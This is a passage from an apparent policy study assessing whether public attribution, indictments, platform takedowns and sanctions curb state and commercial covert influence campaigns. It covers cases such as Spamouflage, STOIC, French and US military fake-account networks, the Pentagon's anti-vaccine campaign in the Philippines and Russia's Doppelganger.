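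Publicly naming attackers may also work slowly, by influencing other governments. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* examines official attributions from 2000 to 2023 and the responses to Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania, and argues that repeated public blame can build a common practice of condemning such conduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* similarly argues that detailed charges reassure allies and show an attacker how deeply US agencies have penetrated its networks. These benefits are plausible, but a government can be widely condemned and still continue its operations. Hinck and Maurer's *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (2019) notes that some analysts credit the 2014 charges against Chinese officers with producing the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. However, the threat of sanctions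 came much closer in time to the agreement.

Sceptics doubt that indictments deter state-backed hackers. The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) counted 120 people in US hacking indictments, 66 of them state-backed. Security experts later told TechTarget that charges had not reduced attacks, though some thought they hampered the groups involved. James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist, blamed a lack of consequences, saying foreign governments know that Washington can identify them but will do nothing more. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) quotes Lewis and cites Iran's election hacking as an example.

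Totals of indictments and later attacks cannot easily show whether indictments deter attacks. The United States indicts the states that hack it most, so a country with many indictments will probably also have many later attacks, even if each indictment prevents a few. An operation that a government quietly abandoned leaves no record to count. Egloff and Smeets argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that revealing a secret may have no political effect, because people also have to treat the exposure as important, and the result depends on how determined the exposed state is.

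Russia and Iran were hard to deter because both were determined and already faced penalties over much larger disputes. A government that wanted good relations with Washington might be easier to deter, as China apparently was in 2020.

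## Platform rules and joint takedowns since 2017

A social media company can close a foreign operative's accounts without an arrest, a trial or the cooperation of the operative's government. Facebook and Twitter began doing this publicly after the 2016 US election, under their own rules. No US law required them to search for covert networks or announce what they found. Unlike UN texts and observers' reports, takedowns directly affect the operators. They have also left a long public record, so researchers can follow what the operators did next.

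### How a takedown works

Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers networks of accounts, pages and groups that work together and use false identities to mislead people. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) stresses that the rule concerns conduct, regardless of what the network posts or whether it is foreign or domestic. Fifty party members can agree to post the same slogan under their own names without breaking the rule, but a marketing firm that posts it through fifty fake voter accounts breaks the rule even if the slogan is true.

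An investigation often starts with a tip from another company, a government agency, a researcher or a journalist. In 2026, information from OpenAI led Meta to a Russian network built around an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute". Investigators then look for evidence that apparently separate accounts have the same operator, such as identical posts made moments apart, shared technical infrastructure, or work passed to the same contractor.

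In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), Pote, Flammini and Menczer tested one such signal, the outside software that accounts used to post on Twitter. Across 43 operations, they found one family of similarly named programs in campaigns linked to 12 countries, including Cuba, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Serbia. They think a commercial service probably rented out the programs, though they could not confirm this. Adding the signal modestly improved an existing detection method.

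Once investigators have mapped a network, the company removes it and uses automated systems to detect attempts to return. The company then publishes the network's country of origin, targets, size and often its advertising spending. It may also share technical details with other platforms, which can search their own services for the same operators.

Naming the operator behind an information operation is harder than naming the country it came from. *How disinformation evolved in 2020*, a Brookings article by two Stanford researchers, examined 147 takedowns that Facebook and Twitter announced between 2018 and 2020. The companies named a specific government, firm or group in 47% of cases in 2018 and 76% in 2020.

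These investigations are separate from the routine deletion of fake accounts. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Meta's David Agranovich told Canadian legislators that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year, over 99% of them before any user complained. By then it had announced just over 200 covert networks in total.

### Cooperation between companies, agencies and researchers

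From 2018, the large platforms met regularly with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to prepare for elections. The agencies described foreign threats and sometimes flagged specific accounts, as the FBI did with Peace Data in 2020, but the companies decided what to remove.

In October 2018 Twitter opened a public archive of posts from accounts it had linked to governments. The archive let outsiders check the company's conclusions and study the operations themselves. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) used about 120 million tweets from 84,262 of these accounts. Facebook published summaries and gave selected researchers fuller access, but it never released a comparable archive.

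The Election Integrity Partnership brought together four research groups for the 2020 US election: the Stanford Internet Observatory, a University of Washington centre, the network analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Analysts looked for false claims about how, when and whether people could vote, or about fraud in the count. They took reports from election officials and others, and alerted platforms to posts that seemed to break platform rules. The partnership reported that platforms labelled, restricted or removed about 35% of the links it sent them. Most of the misleading claims it tracked came from Americans, including prominent people with large followings, so its work had little to do with foreign governments.

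The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation was the most formal of these arrangements. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed it in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Signatories promised to act against fake accounts, make political advertising more transparent, help researchers and report on their progress. Early reports were often vague and hard to compare. A stronger version in 2022, still voluntary, had 34 signatories, more detailed commitments and a common reporting format.

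### Who ran the networks

Meta's published totals are cumulative and count networks by the country they operated from, regardless of who ran them. The 2022 figures come from *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), and the 2024 figures come from SC Media's *Meta*.

| Origin | December 2022 | 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 34 | 39 | 53 |
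| Iran | 29 | 31 | 41 |
| China | 13 or fewer | 11 | 14 |

Meta therefore removed 19 more Russian networks in the 44 months after December 2022, or about five a year, compared with six or seven a year before that. The lower rate does not show that Russian activity fell. Meta removed 14 of the 19 after the 2024 figure, partly because the organisations behind one large Russian campaign, Doppelganger, had started running several smaller ones, which raises the count even if the operators do no more work.

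Nimmo and Agranovich reported that two-thirds of the networks removed by 2022 focused wholly or partly on people in their own country. The share was about 90% in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, but most European and Middle Eastern networks wholly or partly targeted foreigners.

Meta does not publish regular totals by type of operator, but *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial database, lists 214 of its takedowns from 2018 to 2025 with whatever Meta disclosed about who ran them. Six entries are repeats and three contain no usable information. Sorting the other 205 gives these shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

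| Operator | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, armed forces, state media and their known proxies | 60 | 29% |
| Commercial firms | 40 | 20% |
| Parties, campaigns, movements and partisan media | 38 | 19% |
| No organisation named | 67 | 33% |

The sorting requires some judgement. Prigozhin's companies count as state proxies here, for example, while a marketing agency working for a party counts as a firm. Most networks in the third group were domestic. The figure for firms is probably too low, because some of the unnamed operators must also have been contractors. Still, it fits the Brookings count of at least 15 takedowns involving private firms on Facebook and Twitter in 2020, since the database has 13 for Facebook alone.

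Takedown totals also depend on where companies look. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol, 2024) compared removals of state-linked networks between 2018 and 2022 and found that Twitter acted against 22 countries and Meta against 48. Both concentrated on countries with low scores for democracy and political freedom. Authoritarian governments may run more covert campaigns, but the companies also choose whom to investigate, and they have commercial reasons to avoid angering governments in large markets. Meta has also removed networks linked to the French and US armed forces, so it has at least sometimes enforced its rules against the United States and an ally.

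### Influence for hire: Archimedes Group and STOIC

Hiring a firm gives a government or party deniability. Brookings notes that investigators may find technical evidence of the firm's role but rarely of who hired it. If someone exposes the campaign, the client can blame the contractor. But the client also has less control, and a contractor can meet its posting targets without persuading anybody. For example, one Saudi marketing firm's accounts posted strings of hashtags that mixed attacks on Qatar with advertising for a pest exterminator.

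Archimedes Group, an Israeli company, was the first well-known example. In May 2019 Facebook removed its network, which had posed as local news outlets and political organisations in Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia. The network was also active in Latin America and South-East Asia. Archimedes had spent about $812,000 on advertisements. Facebook banned the company and ordered it to stop, but did not name its clients.

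The database lists no later network under the Archimedes name, so the ban may have worked against that company, though a firm can reopen under another name. The trade continued, and in 2022 Meta removed a network run by another Israeli firm, Mind Force, that supported Angola's government and a Nigerian politician. Meta's 2026 report describes a further Israeli operation, probably for several clients, with 1,044 Instagram accounts and political campaigns in countries including Togo, Gabon and Angola. Nothing public connects these operations to Archimedes, but buyers in the same countries could still find a supplier.

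In early 2024 Meta removed a network of accounts run by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and other concerned citizens in the United States and Canada, and praised Israel's conduct in the Gaza war. Meta banned the firm, and OpenAI closed accounts that STOIC had used to write posts. The New York Times then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign, which the ministry denied. No second STOIC network appears in the database up to the end of 2025, but STOIC was one contractor among many, so this is weak evidence about whether its client stopped.

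Profit also explains why companies like these keep appearing. Culliford's *US a top target for foreign, domestic influence operations*, published in 2021 as Facebook released a review of more than 150 networks, quoted the view that, by volume, more operators were motivated by money than by politics. In the database, the five largest known advertising budgets all belonged to networks run by agencies or other firms. These networks spent about $10 million, close to half of all spending Meta disclosed, while all the Russian networks combined spent about $1 million. A ban can threaten an agency's whole business, but its government clients can hire another contractor.

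### Spamouflage, a state campaign that kept returning

Researchers gave the name Spamouflage to a pro-China campaign that mixed political posts with large amounts of unrelated spam. It praised Beijing, attacked its critics and criticised the United States. Platforms began removing it in 2019. In August 2023 Meta announced its largest removal of the campaign, more than 7,700 Facebook accounts, and linked the campaign to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Four months earlier, US prosecutors had charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with running fake accounts to harass dissidents and spread propaganda.

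The campaign had little success with real audiences. Its Facebook pages had about 560,000 followers, but many were fake accounts in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, which the operators were probably not trying to reach. Google, which removes the campaign from YouTube and its other services, counted more than 50,000 instances of its activity in 2022 and more than 65,000 in 2023. Most of the YouTube channels had almost no viewers.

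After 2019, repeated removals pushed Spamouflage's operators increasingly toward platforms with smaller audiences and few investigators, including a Chinese-language financial forum and a local forum in Melbourne. Meta found traces of the operation on more than 50 platforms and websites. In 2024 Graphika found Spamouflage accounts on X and TikTok that posed as American voters before the presidential election, and one of their videos drew about 1.5 million views.

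Takedowns and poor execution probably kept Spamouflage's reach low, and its operators constantly had to rebuild their accounts. The Chinese state kept funding it anyway. The case fits two grades of constraint, made costlier and displaced, but there is no sign that the Chinese state accepted the companies' rule.

### Higher costs and returning operators

Meta reaches a similar conclusion about its own work. In its 2026 report, it says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", though it also argues that steady pressure lowers the quality of campaigns and limits their reach. Meta has an interest in reporting success, so its admission that disruption rarely eliminates threats is more persuasive than its claim about quality and reach.

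Some of the 2026 cases support the claim about reach. The network behind the fake Burke Institute spent about $6,400 on advertisements and had roughly 400 followers when Meta removed it, or about $16 per follower. Others did much better, including a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, that gained about 184,200 page followers in France and Africa for $21,400 in advertising. There is no way to tell how many followers either would have gained if Meta had left it alone.

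The effect of a takedown also depends on its speed. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the spread of illegal posts on a social network in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They found that removing posts within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them, while removing them after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. The model concerned illegal content such as pirated films, and posts from covert political networks may spread differently. But investigators need time to map a whole network, and by the time they remove it, most of its posts may already have reached everyone they were going to reach.

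The strongest measurement of a platform rule's effect concerns X, formerly Twitter, which in November 2025 began showing the country or region from which each account appears to operate. The rule does not remove accounts or posts. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's data contradicted the claim for half of them. Over the next 14 weeks, these accounts posted 13.1% less than expected from the trend among accounts whose locations matched. The relative fall was 29.2% for accounts apparently in Africa and 24.4% for those apparently in Asia. There was almost no fall for those apparently in Europe, where more of the mismatches may be Americans who had moved.

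Readers reposted and replied to the average post as often as before, probably because the location appears on an account's profile page, which few people open. The accounts did post less. However, they had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others and showed no distinctive political leaning. Chuai and colleagues conclude that they look at least as much like fraudsters as foreign propagandists. The study is therefore good evidence that exposure restrains people who need a false identity to make money, but weak evidence about its effect on governments.

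State-backed operators have often come back after takedowns. In October 2019, Facebook removed a campaign in Libya linked to Prigozhin, and in December 2020 it removed another that had a media outlet on the ground, branded merchandise and a daily podcast. The second operation must have cost more than running fake pages, but it was also more convincing. Meta's 2026 report describes a network aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, Libya and other countries, and some of its operators had suspected ties to the defunct Internet Research Agency. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) traces another network to a long-running Iranian operation, and the database connects it to one that Facebook first removed in August 2018.

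Nimmo and Agranovich noted that the Iranian networks removed up to 2020 mostly had links to state media, while from early 2021 the networks were run by smaller groups, including people with a background in teaching English. The change coincided with the US seizure of web domains that the earlier networks had used, so legal action is as likely a cause as Facebook's rule. Different people may have taken over, or the same sponsors may have become harder to identify.

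Operators can also move to places that the rule does not cover. Brookings observed that when Facebook and Twitter removed fake news outlets, the outlets' Telegram channels carried on as before. A rule about false identities also does not easily cover real people who post under their own names. Russian operators were still using unwitting freelancers in 2025, this time in Africa, much as the Internet Research Agency had in 2020.

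Neither the companies nor the researchers have documented a government that gave up covert campaigns because platforms kept removing them. The companies changed their own conduct, while the operators spent more, moved to other platforms, and in some cases reached fewer people.

### The censorship objection

From 2022, American critics argued that this cooperation was censorship. The Constitution forbids the government to suppress lawful speech, but a government that cannot ban a post might still get it removed by asking a company that fears regulation. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration on these grounds. House Republicans made a similar case against the Election Integrity Partnership, which they described as a way for officials to have Americans' posts removed through a university.

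The critics' best example is from October 2020. FBI officials had warned platforms to expect leaks of hacked material before the election. When the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread. The laptop was genuine. Former Twitter executives testified that the government had not directed their decision, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that Facebook should not have limited the story. The FBI's general warning had made the companies suspicious of true reporting about a candidate, even without an order.

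Defenders reply that companies have a right to decide what they publish, and that officials and researchers may speak to them as anyone else can. They also point out that the platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the links the Election Integrity Partnership sent, which is hard to reconcile with coercion. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the states' case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own judgement, had caused the removals. The justices did not decide when persuasion by officials becomes unconstitutional pressure.

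The objection is stronger against the partnership's work than against takedowns for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The partnership judged claims about voting, many of them made by Americans under their own names, and even careful analysts will sometimes get such judgements wrong. A takedown depends on a false identity, so the operators can still express the same opinion openly. Investigators can mistake real activists for a fake network, however, and outsiders cannot easily check their findings without the data. Twitter's archive had provided some of that data.

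### How the voluntary structures shrank

Each of these arrangements depended on people who could withdraw from it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within months laid off the team that investigated misinformation campaigns, according to Mugurtay and colleagues. The company stopped adding to its archive. Pote and colleagues report that X no longer provides the data, has made access to current posts extremely expensive, and has removed the software information they had studied. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. Meta (2026) still publishes its findings, but it moved from quarterly to half-yearly threat reports after May 2025.

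The research groups faced lawsuits, congressional subpoenas and harassment. Stanford wound down most of its Internet Observatory's work in 2024 but denied it was closing the group, and the Election Integrity Partnership did not operate in that year's election. In July 2023 a judge restricted US agencies' contacts with companies, and the agencies stopped briefing them on foreign election threats until 2024. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had handled much of that work. The platforms and agencies that withdrew broke no binding rule.

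Europe instead tied its voluntary code to binding law. X left the EU code in May 2023, and the code had no penalty for leaving. By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the European Commission agreed to bring the code under that law from 1 July. Companies may still decline to sign, but regulators can use the code as a benchmark for compliance, and auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. Meta reported under the code that it had removed one covert network aimed at European countries in the second half of 2025.

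X remained subject to the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included denying researchers access to public data, the kind of access that Twitter had once offered voluntarily.

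## Covert campaigns run by France and the United States

Platforms have also traced covert campaigns to people associated with the French and US armed forces. Both governments publicly support rules against foreign interference. France launched the Paris Call in 2018, and the United States has spent years charging Russians and Iranians over election meddling. They also have more to lose from exposure than Russia or Iran, because their allies care how they behave, their newspapers investigate them and their legislatures can demand explanations. If public criticism can make any government give up covert influence, it should work on these two.

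### French and Russian trolls in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020, twelve days before the Central African Republic voted for a president, Facebook removed three networks aimed at Africa and the Middle East. Two came from Russia and had links to past activity by the Internet Research Agency. The third came from France, and Facebook's announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2020), linked it to "individuals associated with French military". Facebook told the Associated Press, in a story carried by NDTV, that this was the first time it had acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government.

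The French network and one of the Russian ones competed for the same audience. The Central African Republic is a former French colony where Prigozhin's companies had mining interests and his Wagner mercenaries operated.

| | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 61 |
| Pages | 6 | 29 |
| Followers of the pages | About 4,700 | About 263,000 |
| Disclosed advertising | None | About $38,000 |
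| The coming election | Avoided the candidates but alleged Russian interference | Posted heavily about it and praised the government |

Many of the Russian network's followers were in South Africa, but it also dominated in the Central African Republic. Its most popular page there had 50,000 followers, while the most popular French creation about the country, a group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique", had 34.

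Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat*, an analysis of data that Facebook shared, traces the French operation to May 2018, when it apparently began with posts about Mali, where French troops were fighting jihadists. It added the Central African Republic in 2019. That October Facebook exposed several of Prigozhin's African networks, and within weeks the French operators had created new fake accounts and were posting about little except Russian trolls. A fake account with Muhammad Ali's photograph founded the group against fake news. Others shared a doctored photograph of Russian military medics landing in Kyrgyzstan, claiming that it showed 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. Facebook's enforcement against the Russian networks had therefore given the French operators a reason to deceive users themselves.

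The French accounts had only an indirect connection to the election. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, whom the Russian pages praised, was seeking another term, so attacks on his Russian partners could in principle have hurt him. The accounts' audiences were so small that the attacks probably made no difference.

The operation went against advice French officials had already received. In 2018, researchers at the foreign and armed forces ministries recommended that governments leave most of the work against manipulation to journalists and civic groups. They warned that secretly "manipulating the manipulators" would damage a government's credibility if anyone found out. This was advice rather than a pledge. Graphika found no evidence that the French military as an institution had ordered the campaign. The French army did not confirm any involvement and said such activity had become widespread,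 according to The Moscow Times (2020).

### France's published doctrine

Ten months after the takedown, France published rules for its own influence operations. The public version of the doctrine, from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, limits them strictly to military operations outside national territory. Lawfare describes the doctrine as a guide to using social media to counter hostile campaigns and promote French operations abroad. Defence minister Florence Parly presented it in October 2021 and promised that French forces would not destabilise a foreign state by targeting its electoral process (Military Technology, 2021). The Russian foreign ministry accused France of turning information into a field of combat.

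Parly's promise is unusual soft law because France volunteered a limit on its own conduct that went further than the UN norms or the Paris Call. The limit required little change, however, since the accounts that Facebook exposed had already kept away from candidates. It would also allow a similar campaign against Russian mercenaries shortly before a vote, as long as the operators could argue that their target was Moscow and not the election, a claim outsiders have no means of checking.

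French influence work has since expanded. According to Ifri (2026), a French think tank, the government made influence one of its six strategic functions in 2022, and a joint military doctrine now covers it. Ifri argues that disinformation contributed directly to France's military withdrawal from the Sahel, which may explain why Paris wanted to do more. A defence committee report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, also describes how a doctrine for online influence grew into a broader military function.

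France's overall influence activity has therefore not decreased, and its ambitions have grown. It is unknown whether its forces still use fake accounts. The military had a practical reason to drop them, since two years of work had attracted almost no audience in the Central African Republic. The losses in the Sahel explain the new doctrine better than any embarrassment over Facebook's announcement does.

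### The American network of 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests abroad. They gave part of the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published a joint report, *Unheard Voice* (2022). *Unheard Voice* describes a series of covert campaigns over almost five years, aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. They were the largest set of covert pro-Western operations that open-source researchers had analysed by then.

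Twitter's data contained about 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts, some of which belonged to an open US government messaging programme. Meta's contained 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The operators used the same methods as Russian and Iranian ones, including computer-generated portraits and invented news outlets. In Central Asia, ten accounts posed as independent media and attacked Russian foreign policy. The campaigns also criticised Iran and China and opposed extremism, but none focused on an election.

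The accounts reached few people. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Two Central Asian videos went viral, including a news item about an Uzbek farmer who grew apricots and watermelons in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their ties to the US military, so the deception may not have helped.

Neither Twitter nor Meta initially named an operator. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and Meta listed only the United States. In November 2022, Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military.

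By then the Pentagon was reviewing its psychological operations, the military's term for efforts to influence foreign audiences, the Washington Post reported in September. Its spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but did not confirm that the accounts belonged to the American military. Malay Mail (2022) quotes him defending such operations as lawful and "as old as warfare itself", and he added that they might involve untruthful information when directed at adversaries. The Pentagon was therefore checking whether its staff had followed American law and its own policy, and did not accept that deceiving foreign audiences was wrong.

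### The campaign against China's vaccine

The most harmful of the American campaigns became public only in June 2024, when Reuters published an investigation (carried by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, 2024). From spring 2020, the US military used fake accounts to make Filipinos distrust Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first Covid-19 vaccine available in their country. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. A parallel campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East suggested that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law therefore forbade them.

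Commanders saw the campaign as a response to Beijing, which had falsely claimed that the virus came from the US Army and was winning influence by sending medical aid. The campaign did not concern an election, and it ended months before the Philippine presidential election in May 2022. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether the posts discouraged anyone from getting vaccinated. Filipinos already had other reasons to doubt vaccines, including a scandal over a dengue vaccine.

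At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected before the campaign began. Until 2019, the military needed embassy officials' approval for psychological operations in countries at peace, and such opposition might have ended the plan. That year, Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order letting commanders bypass diplomats when acting against China and Russia. Congress had also widened the military's freedom by explicitly authorising clandestine influence operations outside war zones.

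In summer 2020, Facebook executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts, which broke company rules and spread misinformation about Covid-19. The Pentagon promised to stop the Covid-19 propaganda and asked Facebook to leave up accounts that it said served counterterrorism. Some of those accounts stayed online, and the Pentagon broke its voluntary promise within months by continuing the vaccine campaign.

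Soon after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Facebook brought its complaint to the new National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. By spring, the council had ordered the military to stop all messaging against vaccines. Some posts continued through April, and other deceptive messages about Covid-19 ran into the summer. The Pentagon later gave August 2021 as the end date in a document to the Philippine government, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024).

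The vaccine messaging therefore counts as stopped, and the cause is unusually clear. Facebook's complaint had an effect only once it reached officials who could give the military orders. They were shocked that the campaign undermined their own policy of promoting vaccination, and told the military to support all vaccines. They did not end the use of false identities. The accounts that Meta removed in 2022 had been active until July of that year, more than a year after the order. A general norm against covert deception would have stopped both the vaccine messaging and the false identities. The change of president may also have been decisive, since the same complaint had achieved little under the previous administration.

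### The review's outcome and what followed

Complaints about the vaccine campaign had prompted an internal review in late 2021, which intensified after *Unheard Voice* appeared. A senior defence official told Reuters that the Pentagon had since rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, which largely restores a safeguard that existed before 2019. The policy also restricts messages aimed at whole populations. The Pentagon has not published the rules, so outsiders know them only from officials' descriptions.

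The review also found that commanders had too little control over their contractors, and that the main one, General Dynamics IT, had not done enough to hide where the fake accounts came from. Acting on the second criticism would mean deceiving people more carefully. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services to the military.

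For about three years, the Pentagon's wider covert activity was probably harder to carry out because commanders had to consult diplomats who might object. The activity may also have shrunk, but no public figures exist. Domestic scrutiny is the most likely cause, since the review grew after researchers and newspapers drew attention to the accounts. The Pentagon also had reason to be disappointed with the campaigns, which were easy to detect and had hardly any followers.

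Later evidence shows little sign of a lasting change in attitude. Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the US military was seeking machine-learning tools for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. In December 2025 the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) reversed a 2010 renaming meant to shed the older term's bad reputation. Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the restored name to a revival of the "warrior ethos" and ordered a matching revision of the governing instruction.

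In spring 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US embassies in a cable to run campaigns against foreign propaganda and align them with the military's psychological operations, according to Lawfare's *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (2026). Embassies are to recruit local influencers and academics to carry the message. The cable leaves in place the rule that commanders must consult diplomats, but that rule restrains the military only if diplomats are willing to refuse. Refusing will be harder for officials instructed to support the same effort than it was for the six who objected in 2020. The Army closed one of its psychological operations groups in October 2026, but Ioanes (2026), in *US Army’s 8th Psychological Operations Group inactivated*, describes this as part of reshaping its forces to counter global adversaries.

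### Whether free media and oversight make the difference

These cases offer some support for the argument that norms work on governments with free media and independent institutions. American companies and a university exposed the American network, and Reuters found current and former officials willing to describe a secret programme. The Pentagon then investigated itself and changed its rules. Russia's exposed operations have led to nothing comparable, and no Russian official is known to have reviewed the Internet Research Agency's work for deceiving foreigners.

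But publicity came too late to protect the people the vaccine campaign targeted. The campaign had been over for almost three years when Reuters reported it, and the White House had stopped it in secret. The Pentagon conceded "missteps" in its document to Manila, but its spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters cited. He declined to say whether contractors had run them.

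Domestic oversight also protects a country's own citizens better than it protects foreigners. American rules forbid the military to direct propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign did so. France's influence doctrine likewise excludes French territory. Voters, courts and legislators have an interest in defending those limits, but much less interest in protecting Filipinos or Malians from fake accounts. The limits do restrain governments, but mostly at home, whereas a norm against foreign interference is meant to protect people abroad.

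The Philippine Senate opened an inquiry, and its foreign relations chair, Imee Marcos, asked whether the campaign had broken international law and whether the Philippines had any recourse. The Center for Global Development's *It’s Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* proposed a specific prohibition. The White House had already made a narrower promise in 2014, after the CIA used a sham vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. It said the agency would make no operational use of vaccination programmes. That promise did not apply to the Pentagon, or to propaganda about other countries' vaccines.

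## Doppelganger and Storm-1516 after public exposure

Two later Russian campaigns, which Western researchers call Doppelganger and Storm-1516, have continued for years despite repeated exposure by governments, companies and journalists. Russian newspapers and parliament are unlikely to make the operators explain themselves, as American reporters and officials made the Pentagon do. The pressure that exposure creates therefore has to come from abroad, through disapproval or other governments' penalties. The effect of exposure is easier to check for Doppelganger, because most of its exposures have a clear date and researchers kept watching it afterwards.

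### Cloned newspapers

In the summer of 2022, some Facebook advertisements led Europeans to pro-Russian articles on copies of newspaper websites, including those of Germany's Bild and Britain's Guardian. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado et al., 2022), a report for the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, identified copies of at least 17 outlets and dated the campaign to May of that year or earlier. The operators had bought domain names that resembled the real ones. According to ISD's *Pro-Kremlin Network Impersonates Legitimate Websites and Floods Social Media with Lies*, the copies' home pages redirected visitors to the genuine newspapers, so a suspicious reader who checked the home page would have found nothing wrong.

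Qurium, a digital forensics group and EU DisinfoLab's technical partner, studied the servers and listed more than 50 domains in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*. On the same day, 27 September 2022, Meta announced that it had removed more than 1,600 Facebook accounts and about 700 pages. The network had spent roughly $105,000 on advertising, and Meta called it the largest and most complex Russian operation it had disrupted since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

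In December 2022 Meta attributed Doppelganger to two Russian companies, the public relations firm Social Design Agency and the IT firm Struktura. The Russian state's role became clearer in 2024, when the US Justice Department released an affidavit by an FBI agent. According to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), the agent testified that the Social Design Agency worked under the "direction and control" of Vladimir Putin's presidential administration.

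### Activity after each exposure

| Date | Exposure or penalty | What the operators did next |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU DisinfoLab, Qurium and Meta publish their findings | Launched dozens of news sites under invented names from 2023 |
| July 2023 | The EU sanctions seven people and five organisations, including both companies | Kept advertising on Facebook in the EU and began a separate video operation |
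| March 2024 | The US Treasury sanctions both companies and their heads | Were still posting on X and Facebook in early September |
| September 2024 | The United States seizes 32 domains, and European newsrooms publish leaked agency files | Lost many sites, but were still running the campaign in November |

The EU's sanctions froze the companies' assets and banned Europeans from giving them money. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) uses leaked screenshots from the agency's advertising accounts to estimate that, after the sanctions, the agency's advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000. EU DisinfoLab (2026) attributes the limited effect of sanctions on such networks partly to proxies, patchy enforcement, and a failure to notify those who should act. A platform that sells an advertisement to a fake page may not know that the buyer is on a sanctions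 list.

Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) describes a parallel campaign of short videos that the Social Design Agency (SDA) had been running since at least December 2023. *Fool Me Once* (Terroille, Lesser and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from several European and American groups, documented Doppelganger on X and Facebook one day before the United States announced the domain seizures.

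The seizures had the most visible effect, because a US court order can take away a domain whether or not its owner accepts any norm. Many of the campaign's sites went offline that month, according to Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*, but as the title suggests, the campaign came back, and a new domain costs only a few dollars. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) found in November that Doppelganger was persisting despite the countermeasures.

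These findings show that the campaign survived, but not whether it grew or shrank, since each group studied different platforms over different periods. A real but temporary reduction in late 2024 is quite possible. EU DisinfoLab (2024) had concluded a few months earlier that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation. It also noted that each exposure took staff time and legal fees from the defenders and sometimes put researchers at risk, while the operators seemed to have plenty of money.

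### What the agency told its clients

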